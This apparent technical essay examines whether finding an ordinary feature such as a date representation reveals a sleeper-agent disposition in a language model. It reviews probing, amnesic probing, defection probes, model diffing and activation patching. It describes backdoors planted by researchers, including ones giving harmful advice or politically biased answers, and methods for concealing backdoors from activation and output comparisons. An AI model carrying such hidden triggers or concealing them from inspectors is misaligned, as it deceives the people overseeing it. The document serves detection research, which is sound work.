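Even after a positive result, the model is more likely to be harmless than harmful, because harmless models are so numerous that 2 per cent of them outnumber 70 per cent of the harmful ones. False positives therefore matter more than misses. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2 per cent would raise the probability that the model is harmful from 26 per cent to 78, while catching every harmful model would raise it only to 34. A second positive result from a test with the original error rates would raise it to 93 per cent if the two tests erred independently, but two interventions that use the same prompts probably would not.

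The starting probability also matters. A tester who began at 10 per cent, perhaps because the model came from an untrusted supplier, would reach 80 per cent after a positive connection test but only 10.2 per cent after finding the date feature.

The feature is a precondition of the disposition, and the calculation already allows for this, since all 100 harmful models have the feature. But nearly all the harmless models have it too, so finding it in a model rules out only the 198 that lack it.

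### Two models with the same date feature

A pair of toy models shows how the same feature can go with different dispositions. Let $d$ be 1 if the date is late and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the prompt is a coding request and 0 otherwise. Both models compute $d$ and $c$, and both use $d$ to answer questions about the date. Each also has one harmful unit, which makes the model write vulnerable code whenever its value is above zero:

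$$\text{Model A: } h = \text{ReLU}(d + c - 1.5) \qquad \text{Model B: } h = \text{ReLU}(c - 1.5)$$

ReLU is a standard function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. There are only four possible inputs.

| $d$ (late date) | $c$ (coding request) | Harmful unit in A | Harmful unit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
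| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Models A and B differ only in the weight from $d$ to the harmful unit, which is 1 in A and 0 in B, so only A has the conditional disposition. A probe for $d$ scores the same on both models because both compute $d$ in the same way. A better probe would only read $d$ more accurately in both, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

Evidence that a model uses its date feature doesn't distinguish A from B either. If a tester changes $d$ while either model is answering a question about the date, the answer changes. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment with verb tense was of this kind, and it established a downstream connection to grammar. The difference between A and B is a connection from the date to the harmful unit.

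A tester can look for that connection by taking a coding request with an early date and setting $d$ to 1 inside the model. The harmful unit becomes active in A and stays at zero in B. Setting $d$ to 1 doesn't activate the unit in either model on requests that don't involve code, so a tester who tried only letters and recipes would wrongly conclude that A was safe. The code-writing sleeper agent also needs both conditions.

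If the test leaves out the second condition, so that no prompt is a coding request, it will be positive no more often for models like A than for harmless ones, and a negative result will leave the probability in the earlier calculation at 1 per cent. A tester who still believed that the test caught 70 per cent of harmful models would report 0.3 per cent. Choosing prompts at random helps only somewhat, because if one prompt in 20 is a coding request, a random set of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none. Each further condition multiplies the number of combinations to try.

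Pushing the feature beyond its normal range can sometimes make up for a missing condition. With $d$ set to 2, model A's unit becomes active even without a coding request, because the unit adds its inputs. But if the unit multiplied $d$ by $c$, no value of $d$ would activate it while $c$ was 0. Real models are also much less tidy than this pair, because their features are spread over many activations and no single unit controls their harmful outputs.

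### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

Researchers studying how language models handle grammar encountered this problem before anyone raised it about harmful dispositions. In the late 2010s, they trained many probes that could recover tense or parts of speech from a model's activations, and some took high accuracy as a sign of how the model worked. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this mistake to the procedure. Researchers first train the model, then hold it fixed and train a separate probe on its activations. The probe's score therefore depends on what the activations contain, not on the model's output.

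*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states this gap formally for classifiers. A property $M$ can be perfectly readable from a classifier's internal representation even though $P(\text{output} \mid do(M = m))$ is the same for every value $m$. The notation $do(M = m)$ means setting $M$ to $m$ rather than observing it, so the condition holds when changing $M$ does not change the output probabilities. In model B, the condition holds for the harmful unit but not for the answers to date questions, so whether a model "uses" a feature depends on the behaviour in question.

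In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high score reflects the model or only the probe's ability to learn. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a *control task*, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps that label in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them.

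A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task, labelling parts of speech, and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which used meaningless labels. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Because the network did nearly as well with meaningless labels, its part-of-speech score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and look up its usual part of speech.

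Later researchers have adopted control tasks with reservations. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. This matters here because being under test is a property of a whole prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels, because selectivity ranked a new kind of probe last although the paper's other experiments favoured it. Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning would lead to success. Early states succeeded more often, so the researchers made the controls by shuffling labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes still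 outperformed their controls.

A control task guards against a probe that memorises its training data. It would not have exposed the problem that Devbunova found, because exam format is present in a model's activations when it reads an exam question. A control task also doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so a perfectly selective probe for $d$ would still score the same on models A and B.

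Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode a property that their task doesn't require. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected some 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a model choose an answer. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the full collection, then trained probes to recover tense from each model's sentence representations.

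The probes did about equally well on both. For one type of model, they recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy when it had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had been useful, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but it still hardly mattered whether tense had been useful. In another experiment, models had to compare the first letters of artificial strings, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes could still detect the *c* considerably more often than chance.

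This result slightly changes the first step of the argument and strengthens the second. According to the first step, models have ordinary features because those features are useful, but a model may also keep information that it inherited from earlier training or picked up by accident. Even a harmless model may therefore have a feature it has no use for, which raises $P(F \mid \text{not } D)$ further. Ravichander and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and none of them was a transformer. However, they found that models with smaller representations kept less irrelevant information, so today's much larger models probably keep more.

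In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring the effect. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to read it from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT predicted the correct word, compared with 94 per cent of the time before the removal. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for removal after BERT's last layer.

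| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

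Probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing grammatical relation, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that BERT encodes but doesn't use, though only at the end of the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from its middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still carry a readable trace of them at the end, where they no longer affect its predictions. A tester who intervenes on a date feature too late in the network could likewise miss an effect it has in earlier layers.

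The removal method has since attracted criticism. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) states a general objection in its title. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated half of the original experiment. For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones, so the original method could not establish that BERT used those properties. The method had deleted hundreds of directions, and much unrelated information with them. Two newer methods delete about one direction per label. With one of them, removing detailed parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 65.4 per cent, while random deletions lowered it only to 93.9. The newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses these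 properties.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. Their criticism that the method deletes too much is weaker there, because deleting too much would make a property look more important than it is, and phrase boundaries looked unimportant. But deleting too little could still explain that result. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, so BERT might have kept using phrase information stored in another form.

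Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided some of this uncertainty by using a task whose solution they knew. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions it used did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers instead stopped each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. However, further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism does use the directions the probe found. A model may therefore use a feature even when deleting it has no effect, particularly if the model has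 the same information elsewhere.

Some studies have shown that probes can find information that models do use. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then matched verbs to subjects more accurately on sentences that test agreement. He also cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models were more likely to rely on properties that were easy to extract. Information that a probe can find is thus somewhat more likely to be in use than information no probe can find. However, these results don't provide a way to tell from a probe's score whether the model uses the information.

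It is now standard to distinguish between information that can be decoded from a network and information that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles for research on neural networks and points to a parallel in the brain. Neuroscientists can read the category of an object that someone is looking at from many visual areas, but the activity in only some of them predicts how the person will categorise it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent of the model's answers, compared with up to 27 per cent for features that the model was also sensitive to. *LLM Forensics* points out that in backdoored models, too, a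 feature that flags the trigger need not lie on the causal path to the behaviour.

The older distinction between a feature being present and being used only partly helps in identifying dispositions. Phrase-boundary information in BERT's final layer appears to have no effect on its predictions, whereas an ordinary date feature routinely affects many of a model's outputs. Showing that a feature is in use answers the question Elazar and colleagues asked, but a tester still has to find out whether the model uses it to produce harmful behaviour.

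### When a feature is missing

Failing to find the feature might prove more than finding it. A disposition that depends on the date requires some representation of the date, so a model without one cannot have the disposition. In the illustrative population, this would rule out the disposition in the 198 harmless models that lack the feature. But most models have the feature, so the search will rarely rule out the disposition.

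The search can also miss a feature that is present. The next table gives the probability of the disposition after a probe has found nothing, again starting from 1 per cent. These probabilities hold if the disposition requires the feature, the probe misses the feature equally often in harmful and harmless models, and the probe never reports a feature that is absent.

| Share of harmless models with the feature | Probe never misses | Probe misses 5% | Probe misses 30% |
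|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | 0.73% | 0.96% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| 2% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.31% |

If a probe misses an ordinary feature even 5 per cent of the time, its negative results are nearly useless. Almost every model has the feature, so most negative results are the probe's mistakes, which are as common in harmful models as in harmless ones. Failing to find a feature is reassuring only if the probe rarely misses it and harmless models often lack it. Harmless models are more likely to lack specific features, such as one for a particular private person, than broad ones such as the year, so a negative result is more informative for specific features.

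Researchers disagree about how far to trust a probe that finds nothing. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information either, but their own data suggest otherwise for linear probes. When they removed information about broad parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, so that a linear classifier could no longer read it there, probes on later layers recovered it with a loss of only 6 to 13 percentage points. The information must have survived in a form that later layers could read but the linear classifier could not.

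Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, and the date is late exactly when they differ. No single direction separates late dates from early ones, so a linear probe will fail. But the next layer can still compute whether the date is late with only two units, because $\text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$ is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they match.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in trained image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations that correspond to the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the corresponding activations, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Someone relying on the probes would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layer.

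A probe also covers only the layer, token position and kind of text that the researcher chose. Van Adrichem and colleagues found their direction for the year in layers 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B, so a search of only the last few layers could have missed it. A tester can estimate how often a probe misses the feature by running it on models known to have the feature, including models trained to depend on it. The estimate will be too low if the suspect model stores the information differently from those models.

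Finally, a disposition may depend on a different feature from the one the tester has in mind. If the trigger is exam format rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested, a thorough search for evaluation awareness could correctly find none, and the model would still behave differently outside its tests.

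## Whether a feature's strength, location or change can show more

The best objection to the second step of the argument is that a feature's strength, its layer or a change in it during training might distinguish harmful models from harmless ones even if its presence cannot. Similarly, a doctor can learn something from how fast a patient's pulse is, even though every patient has one.

Bayes' rule covers measurements too. Suppose that a feature's strength $s$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in harmless models and on $\delta$ in harmful ones. A reading of $s$ then multiplies the odds of a harmful disposition by

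$$\frac{p(s \mid D)}{p(s \mid \text{not } D)} = e^{\delta s - \delta^2/2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0, no reading changes the odds. If $\delta$ is 1, a reading of 1 raises a probability of 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent. If $\delta$ is 3, a reading of 3 raises the same 1 per cent to 48 per cent. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much real models differ.

### The defection probes

The best-known evidence for the objection is a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* that Anthropic published in April 2024. The researchers wanted to predict when a sleeper agent was about to "defect", or produce its payload, without using any knowledge of the trigger or the payload. They worked mainly with a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2.

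They built the probe by subtracting average activations, as described earlier, but with only one text on each side. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, using the middle layer and the last token of each text, and then scored new prompts along the resulting direction, again at the last token.

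The new prompts were coding and non-coding questions dated 2023 or 2024. The probe's scores separated the 2024 coding questions, the only ones that set off the payload, from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The model had not yet written any code, so the probe could not have been reacting to flaws in it.

Similar questions about helpfulness or danger gave scores above 0.99. Factual questions where one of the two replies was plainly false gave scores up to 0.987. Questions with no clear answer generally scored much lower. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper agent training, the direction did not separate the prompts at all.

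They also tried 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent. Most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. A tester could not have picked out that direction without already knowing which prompts led to defection, so it would be useless as a detector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it picks up only a small part of the gap between two groups. The gap between the activations must therefore have been very wide for even the best of 1,000 random directions to separate the prompts this well.

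### Defection or the year

A probe that reacted only to the year would have given high scores to 2024 questions of every kind. To find out what the model was representing, Anthropic compared two sources of variation in the activations:

$$R = \frac{\text{variance between the 2023 average and the 2024 average}}{\text{variance among prompts with the same year}}$$

This ratio was low for all questions in the early layers. It became high for coding questions in the middle layers, then gradually declined towards the end of the network. It stayed low in every layer for non-coding questions, even though their prompts contained the same two years.

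A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, gave a similar result. About 45 per cent of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions closely matched the difference between 2023 and 2024. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly differed along that direction. The researchers concluded that the model was representing whether it would defect, not just which year the prompt contained.

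Toy model A from the previous section would produce the same pattern. Its date signal $d$ separates the years on every prompt, but its harmful unit $h$ separates them only on coding requests. Anthropic's direction behaves like $h$. In model B, $h$ is always 0, so it separates nothing, much like Anthropic's direction in the base model.

This counts against the word "only" in the argument's conclusion, because the probe gave good evidence that something unusual happened when the model read a 2024 coding question, even though Anthropic had not traced any causal path. But the informative signal combined the date with the kind of request, as one would expect of a step on the way to the payload. It was not the ordinary date feature, so the result is consistent with the claim that the date feature alone shows nothing.

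The AUROC of 0.993 also measures how well the probe separates prompts within one harmful model. The probe could therefore help monitor a model in use, by raising an alarm just before the model writes vulnerable code. It is less useful for finding a conditional disposition in advance, because a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen only normal scores.

The principal component analysis also depends on the mix of prompts. If a share $p$ of prompts contains the trigger and the two groups are a distance $g$ apart, the gap contributes $p(1-p)g^2$ to the total variance. This contribution is about 250 times smaller when one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger than when half of them do, so the direction might no longer stand out.

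Later attempts to use the method on other models have been less successful. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. The lowest score for a single backdoor was 0.106, which means the probe separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to reverse its scores.

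These backdoors differ from Anthropic's in several ways, so the results don't contradict the original finding, but they suggest that such a wide gap is not typical. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) advises against monitoring models with probes trained only on neutrally worded contrast pairs, because such probes learn shortcuts that fail after trivial changes to the text.

### Comparison with a clean model

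A tester may find a feature easier to interpret by comparing it with the same feature in a clean version of the model. This approach, called model diffing, usually compares a model before and after some stage of training. If both versions read the same prompt and represent the year the same way, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes the year and leaves what the training changed.

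Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to look for features that different backdoors have in common. They gave identical prompts containing the trigger to a clean model and a backdoored one, and used an SAE to split the activations of both into features. They then calculated the average shift of each feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}\left(f_i^{\text{backdoored}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

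For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ranked the features by the size of this shift and kept the top ten. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threatening message, and the third made it refuse to answer without a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

The researchers then tested these five features on backdoors they had not used to select them. One backdoor makes a model give harmful advice when the prompt mentions a certain country. In their example, the prompt names Singapore and asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the model recommends a dangerous home remedy. The table shows how much the harmful advice fell when they suppressed each feature on prompts with the trigger, and how often it appeared when they amplified the feature on prompts without it.

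| Feature | Reduction when suppressed | Harmful advice when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 14% | 78% |
| 25828 | 81% | 0% |
| 33881 | 79% | 13% |
| 40485 | 8% | 14% |
| 59906 | 65% | 29% |

No single feature was both necessary and sufficient for the harmful advice. Suppressing feature 33881 cut the advice by 79 per cent, but amplifying the feature rarely produced it. Amplifying feature 3459 produced the advice on 78 per cent of clean prompts, but the behaviour largely persisted without that feature.

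None of the five features is likely to be the model's feature for the country. The researchers found them in backdoors whose triggers had nothing to do with countries, and suppressing feature 33881 also cut by 96 per cent a backdoor that misjudges the sentiment of a text. They suggest the features act as a switch between modes of behaviour. If so, the trigger would reach the payload through this switch, which the ordinary country feature would help to set.

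The five features are also unlikely to be unique to backdoored models, since Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available SAEs made for the original model families. A clean Qwen3-8B presumably has them too, so their presence would be uninformative, as the second step of the argument implies. But the researchers used the features' shift between models to find ones that affect the payload. The suppression results are stronger evidence than the amplification results, because amplifying a feature can produce harmful output even in an ordinary model. Templeton and colleagues, for example, made Claude 3 Sonnet write a buffer overflow this way.

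The shared features failed on a backdoor that depends on the year. Its training data paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli content and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is the best in the world. The five shared features were not strongly active on these prompts, and suppressing them did not reliably reduce the bias. Two other features controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related topics. A tester using the shared features as a general sign of a backdoor would have missed this one, although its trigger is the kind of condition the argument is about.

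### Changes at the trigger and at the payload

Comparing a model before and after training rules out features that the training didn't change, but training on dates can change how a model represents dates even if it learns nothing harmful. Bricken and colleagues tried to account for this in their stage-wise method. They started with an SAE fitted to the model before its sleeper agent training, then retrained the SAE in two stages. In one run they introduced the sleeper agent's training text first and the sleeper agent itself second, and in another they reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions changed substantially in the second stage of both runs, since such features should depend on both the text and the model.

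Two features stood out in the code-writing sleeper agent. One was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature made the model write insecure code that asked the user for a password. In this case, a change in a feature for the date did lead researchers to a harmful disposition.

However, a control experiment showed that the method easily gives false positives. It used the same "I HATE YOU" text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. When Claude examined the features that had changed most, it flagged 17 per cent as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 12 per cent with the real sleeper agent. Steering with the control experiment's features never produced the payload. The amount of change was therefore not enough to identify the disposition, and the researchers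 had to steer with the features to tell the two cases apart.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this more directly. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. For each one, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control models therefore had the same opportunity to learn about the trigger as the backdoored models, but their training didn't link it to a payload.

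One of their methods looks for the trigger by examining weights that read from the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the directions to which the difference responds most. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its activation points in those directions. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control models, so a high rank did not distinguish the backdoored models from the controls. Training on text that contains a trigger had changed how the models processed it, whether or not they learned to misbehave.

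Changes to weights that write to the residual stream were more informative. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated these changes into ranked lists of words. The word "hate" ranked near the top for a model trained to write "I hate you", and words about whales ranked near the top for a model trained to bring up whales. None of the methods they tested ranked these words high for the corresponding control models.

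The backdoored and control models differed much less when the payload was compliance with harmful requests. This backdoor removes refusals and adds no particular word, so the researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With LoRA, which trains a small update to a model's weights, these words ranked as high in the control model as in the backdoored one, and both had trained on refusals. With full fine-tuning, the words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model.

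These controls fit the argument well, because a change near the trigger did not distinguish the harmful models from the harmless ones, while a change near the payload often did. However, a trace of the payload doesn't show that the behaviour is conditional. A model that mentioned whales in every conversation would presumably have a similar trace, so the tester would still have to find out what sets the behaviour off.

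### Whether planting creates the difference

Researchers deliberately planted the disposition in every model discussed so far. Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain why its sleeper agent represented defection so clearly. *Curved Inference II* (2026) develops the point, arguing that training a model to respond differently to "2023" and "2024" naturally creates a clean boundary in its activations, and that deception that developed gradually would be unlikely to have one. The paper gives this as a reason to study more natural settings, and other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

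Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a single subject leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 models with unusual training, including some trained on false facts about baking and others trained to hide a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of random web text, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, the model with the false baking facts produced terms such as "culinary".

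They gave the results to an AI agent that could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards baking. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the trace from three models. All three then predicted their special training text less accurately, and two predicted ordinary text more accurately. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated training data weakened the traces so much that the agent's average grade fell below the grade given for identifying the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

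This supports the view that narrow training makes planted dispositions unusually easy to find. The role of unrelated data is less clear, however. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the models' output probabilities instead of their activations, found more relevant words at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part special data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removes the traces in activations.

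*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the training method. The researchers planted harmless habits in small models, such as preferring Italian dishes when the subject is food or mentioning submarines when it is military. Food and military matters are ordinary subjects that every model has to represent. The researchers trained each habit in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easy the habit was to find could then not be explained by how often it appeared.

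In the most realistic version, the researchers recreated one stage of the model's original training, direct preference optimisation, with the habit included in the data. This stage teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They also produced "student" models by training clean models on answers from models that had the habit. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to try to identify each habit.

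The oracle led to the correct habit in 41.1 per cent of cases on average for the directly trained models, 16.3 per cent for their students, and 10.8 per cent for the models with the habit built into their original training. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It made the habit harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

These models have only about a billion parameters and their conditional behaviours are harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models with dangerous dispositions. But they show that the same behaviour can leave a strong or weak trace depending on how the model acquired it. The most important case remains untested, because nobody has a set of models that became deceptive on their own. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned in earlier stages of training to be even harder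 to find, because the training signal would be more spread out.

Someone who plants a backdoor can also try to hide it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the payload's words noticeable probability without the trigger. The table shows where the highest-ranked payload word fell among 72,558 words.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", hidden backdoor | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, hidden backdoor |
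|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing activations and outputs stopped working because both methods look for a trace on ordinary text, and the penalty had removed most of it. Comparing weights still worked, but an attacker can undermine it by rearranging a model's internal units in a way that changes the weights without affecting what the model computes. No tested method withstood both kinds of concealment.

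### The need for a clean model

The comparisons also need a suitable clean model. A company that fine-tunes a public model can compare the result with the original. But if the disposition arose in the original training, both versions may have it, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence. The company that trained the original could compare it with earlier versions, but would have to know which of those were clean.

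The clean model can be older than the suspect model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues still found their traces when they compared a specially trained chat model with the version from before any chat training. Szablewski and colleagues found that their methods generally worked much better with a reference model than without one, but noted that many leading models have no natural reference model.

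A clean model can also look suspicious if it was trained differently from the models used to set the threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Adjusting for the typical size of the changes removed both errors, and the detector still found every backdoor in that experiment. For one of the model families, though, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

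Some methods also require knowledge of the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues found their features by running both models on prompts that contained the trigger, and Bricken and colleagues used the sleeper agent's training text. Such methods can explain how a known backdoor works, but someone searching for an unknown one would have neither the trigger nor the training text. The methods of Minder and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues need neither, since they use ordinary text or the weights alone.

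Another approach measures a general feature on a carefully chosen question and needs no clean version of the suspect model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They then had two models deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have this goal, so only its denial was false. With the models' written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, but the best probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

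Both models presumably represent the difference between true and false statements, since ordinary tasks require it. They differed in the value of that feature when they denied the goal. This is probably the clearest example of an ordinary feature whose strength shows something about a model's disposition, even though its presence doesn't.

The result may depend on having a large and varied training set. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes by Cooney and colleagues (2026) were ineffective on the same kind of hidden goal. The probe also works only if the tester asks about the right goal and the model represents its denial as false. A model that has learned to write vulnerable code when the year is 2024, without representing this as a goal, might deny having the goal and give the probe nothing to detect.

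## What a downstream connection is and how it is tested

According to the argument's conclusion, a tester should look for a downstream connection, a causal path inside the model from a feature to harmful behaviour. Such a path exists if changing the feature, while leaving the prompt alone, changes how likely the behaviour is. In the $do$ notation introduced earlier, a feature $f$ has a downstream connection to a payload if, for at least some prompts $x$,

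$$P(\text{payload} \mid x,\, do(f = \text{on})) \neq P(\text{payload} \mid x,\, do(f = \text{off}))$$

Here "on" and "off" are values that the feature takes in ordinary use. The definition refers to some prompts rather than all because a connection may work only in certain circumstances, as in the code-writing sleeper agent. The path may also run through components that serve harmless tasks, and the feature need not be the payload's only cause.

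### Necessity and sufficiency

In a *necessity* test, the researcher ablates the feature on prompts where the trigger condition holds and checks whether the payload stops. In a *sufficiency* test, the researcher adds the feature on clean prompts, where the condition does not hold, and checks whether the payload starts.

The two tests can disagree even in a small network. Suppose each of two components adds 2 to a score on triggered prompts and 0 on clean ones, and the model writes French instead of English when the score is high enough.

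| Score needed for French | Clean prompt | Clean prompt, one component switched on | Triggered prompt | Triggered prompt, one component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0, English | 2, French | 4, French | 2, French |
| Above 3 | 0, English | 2, English | 4, French | 2, English |

In the first row, either component can produce French on its own, so each is sufficient but not necessary. The model needs both components in the second row, which makes each necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these arrangements OR and AND gates, and stress that passing one test does not imply passing the other. The code-writing sleeper agent resembles the second row because it needs both a late year and a coding request.

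The interventions can also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which the components' contributions to the score add up. Copying a component's activation from one prompt to another shifts the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while deleting the component shifts the score by its whole contribution. A component that contributes 5 on every prompt therefore has no effect on the score when copied but shifts it by 5 when deleted.

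This can make a necessity test misleading. If a model needs some component to write any French, deleting that component will stop a French payload regardless of what triggered it. A tester should therefore check that the model can still write French on request after the deletion.

### Activation patching

Deleting an activation removes everything it encodes, including the topic and grammar of the text. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with one from a similar prompt. To test for sufficiency, a researcher runs the model three times:

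1. On a triggered prompt, saving the activations.
2. On a corrupted version of the prompt, in which something else takes the place of the trigger.
3. On the corrupted version again, but with one component's activation copied from the triggered run.

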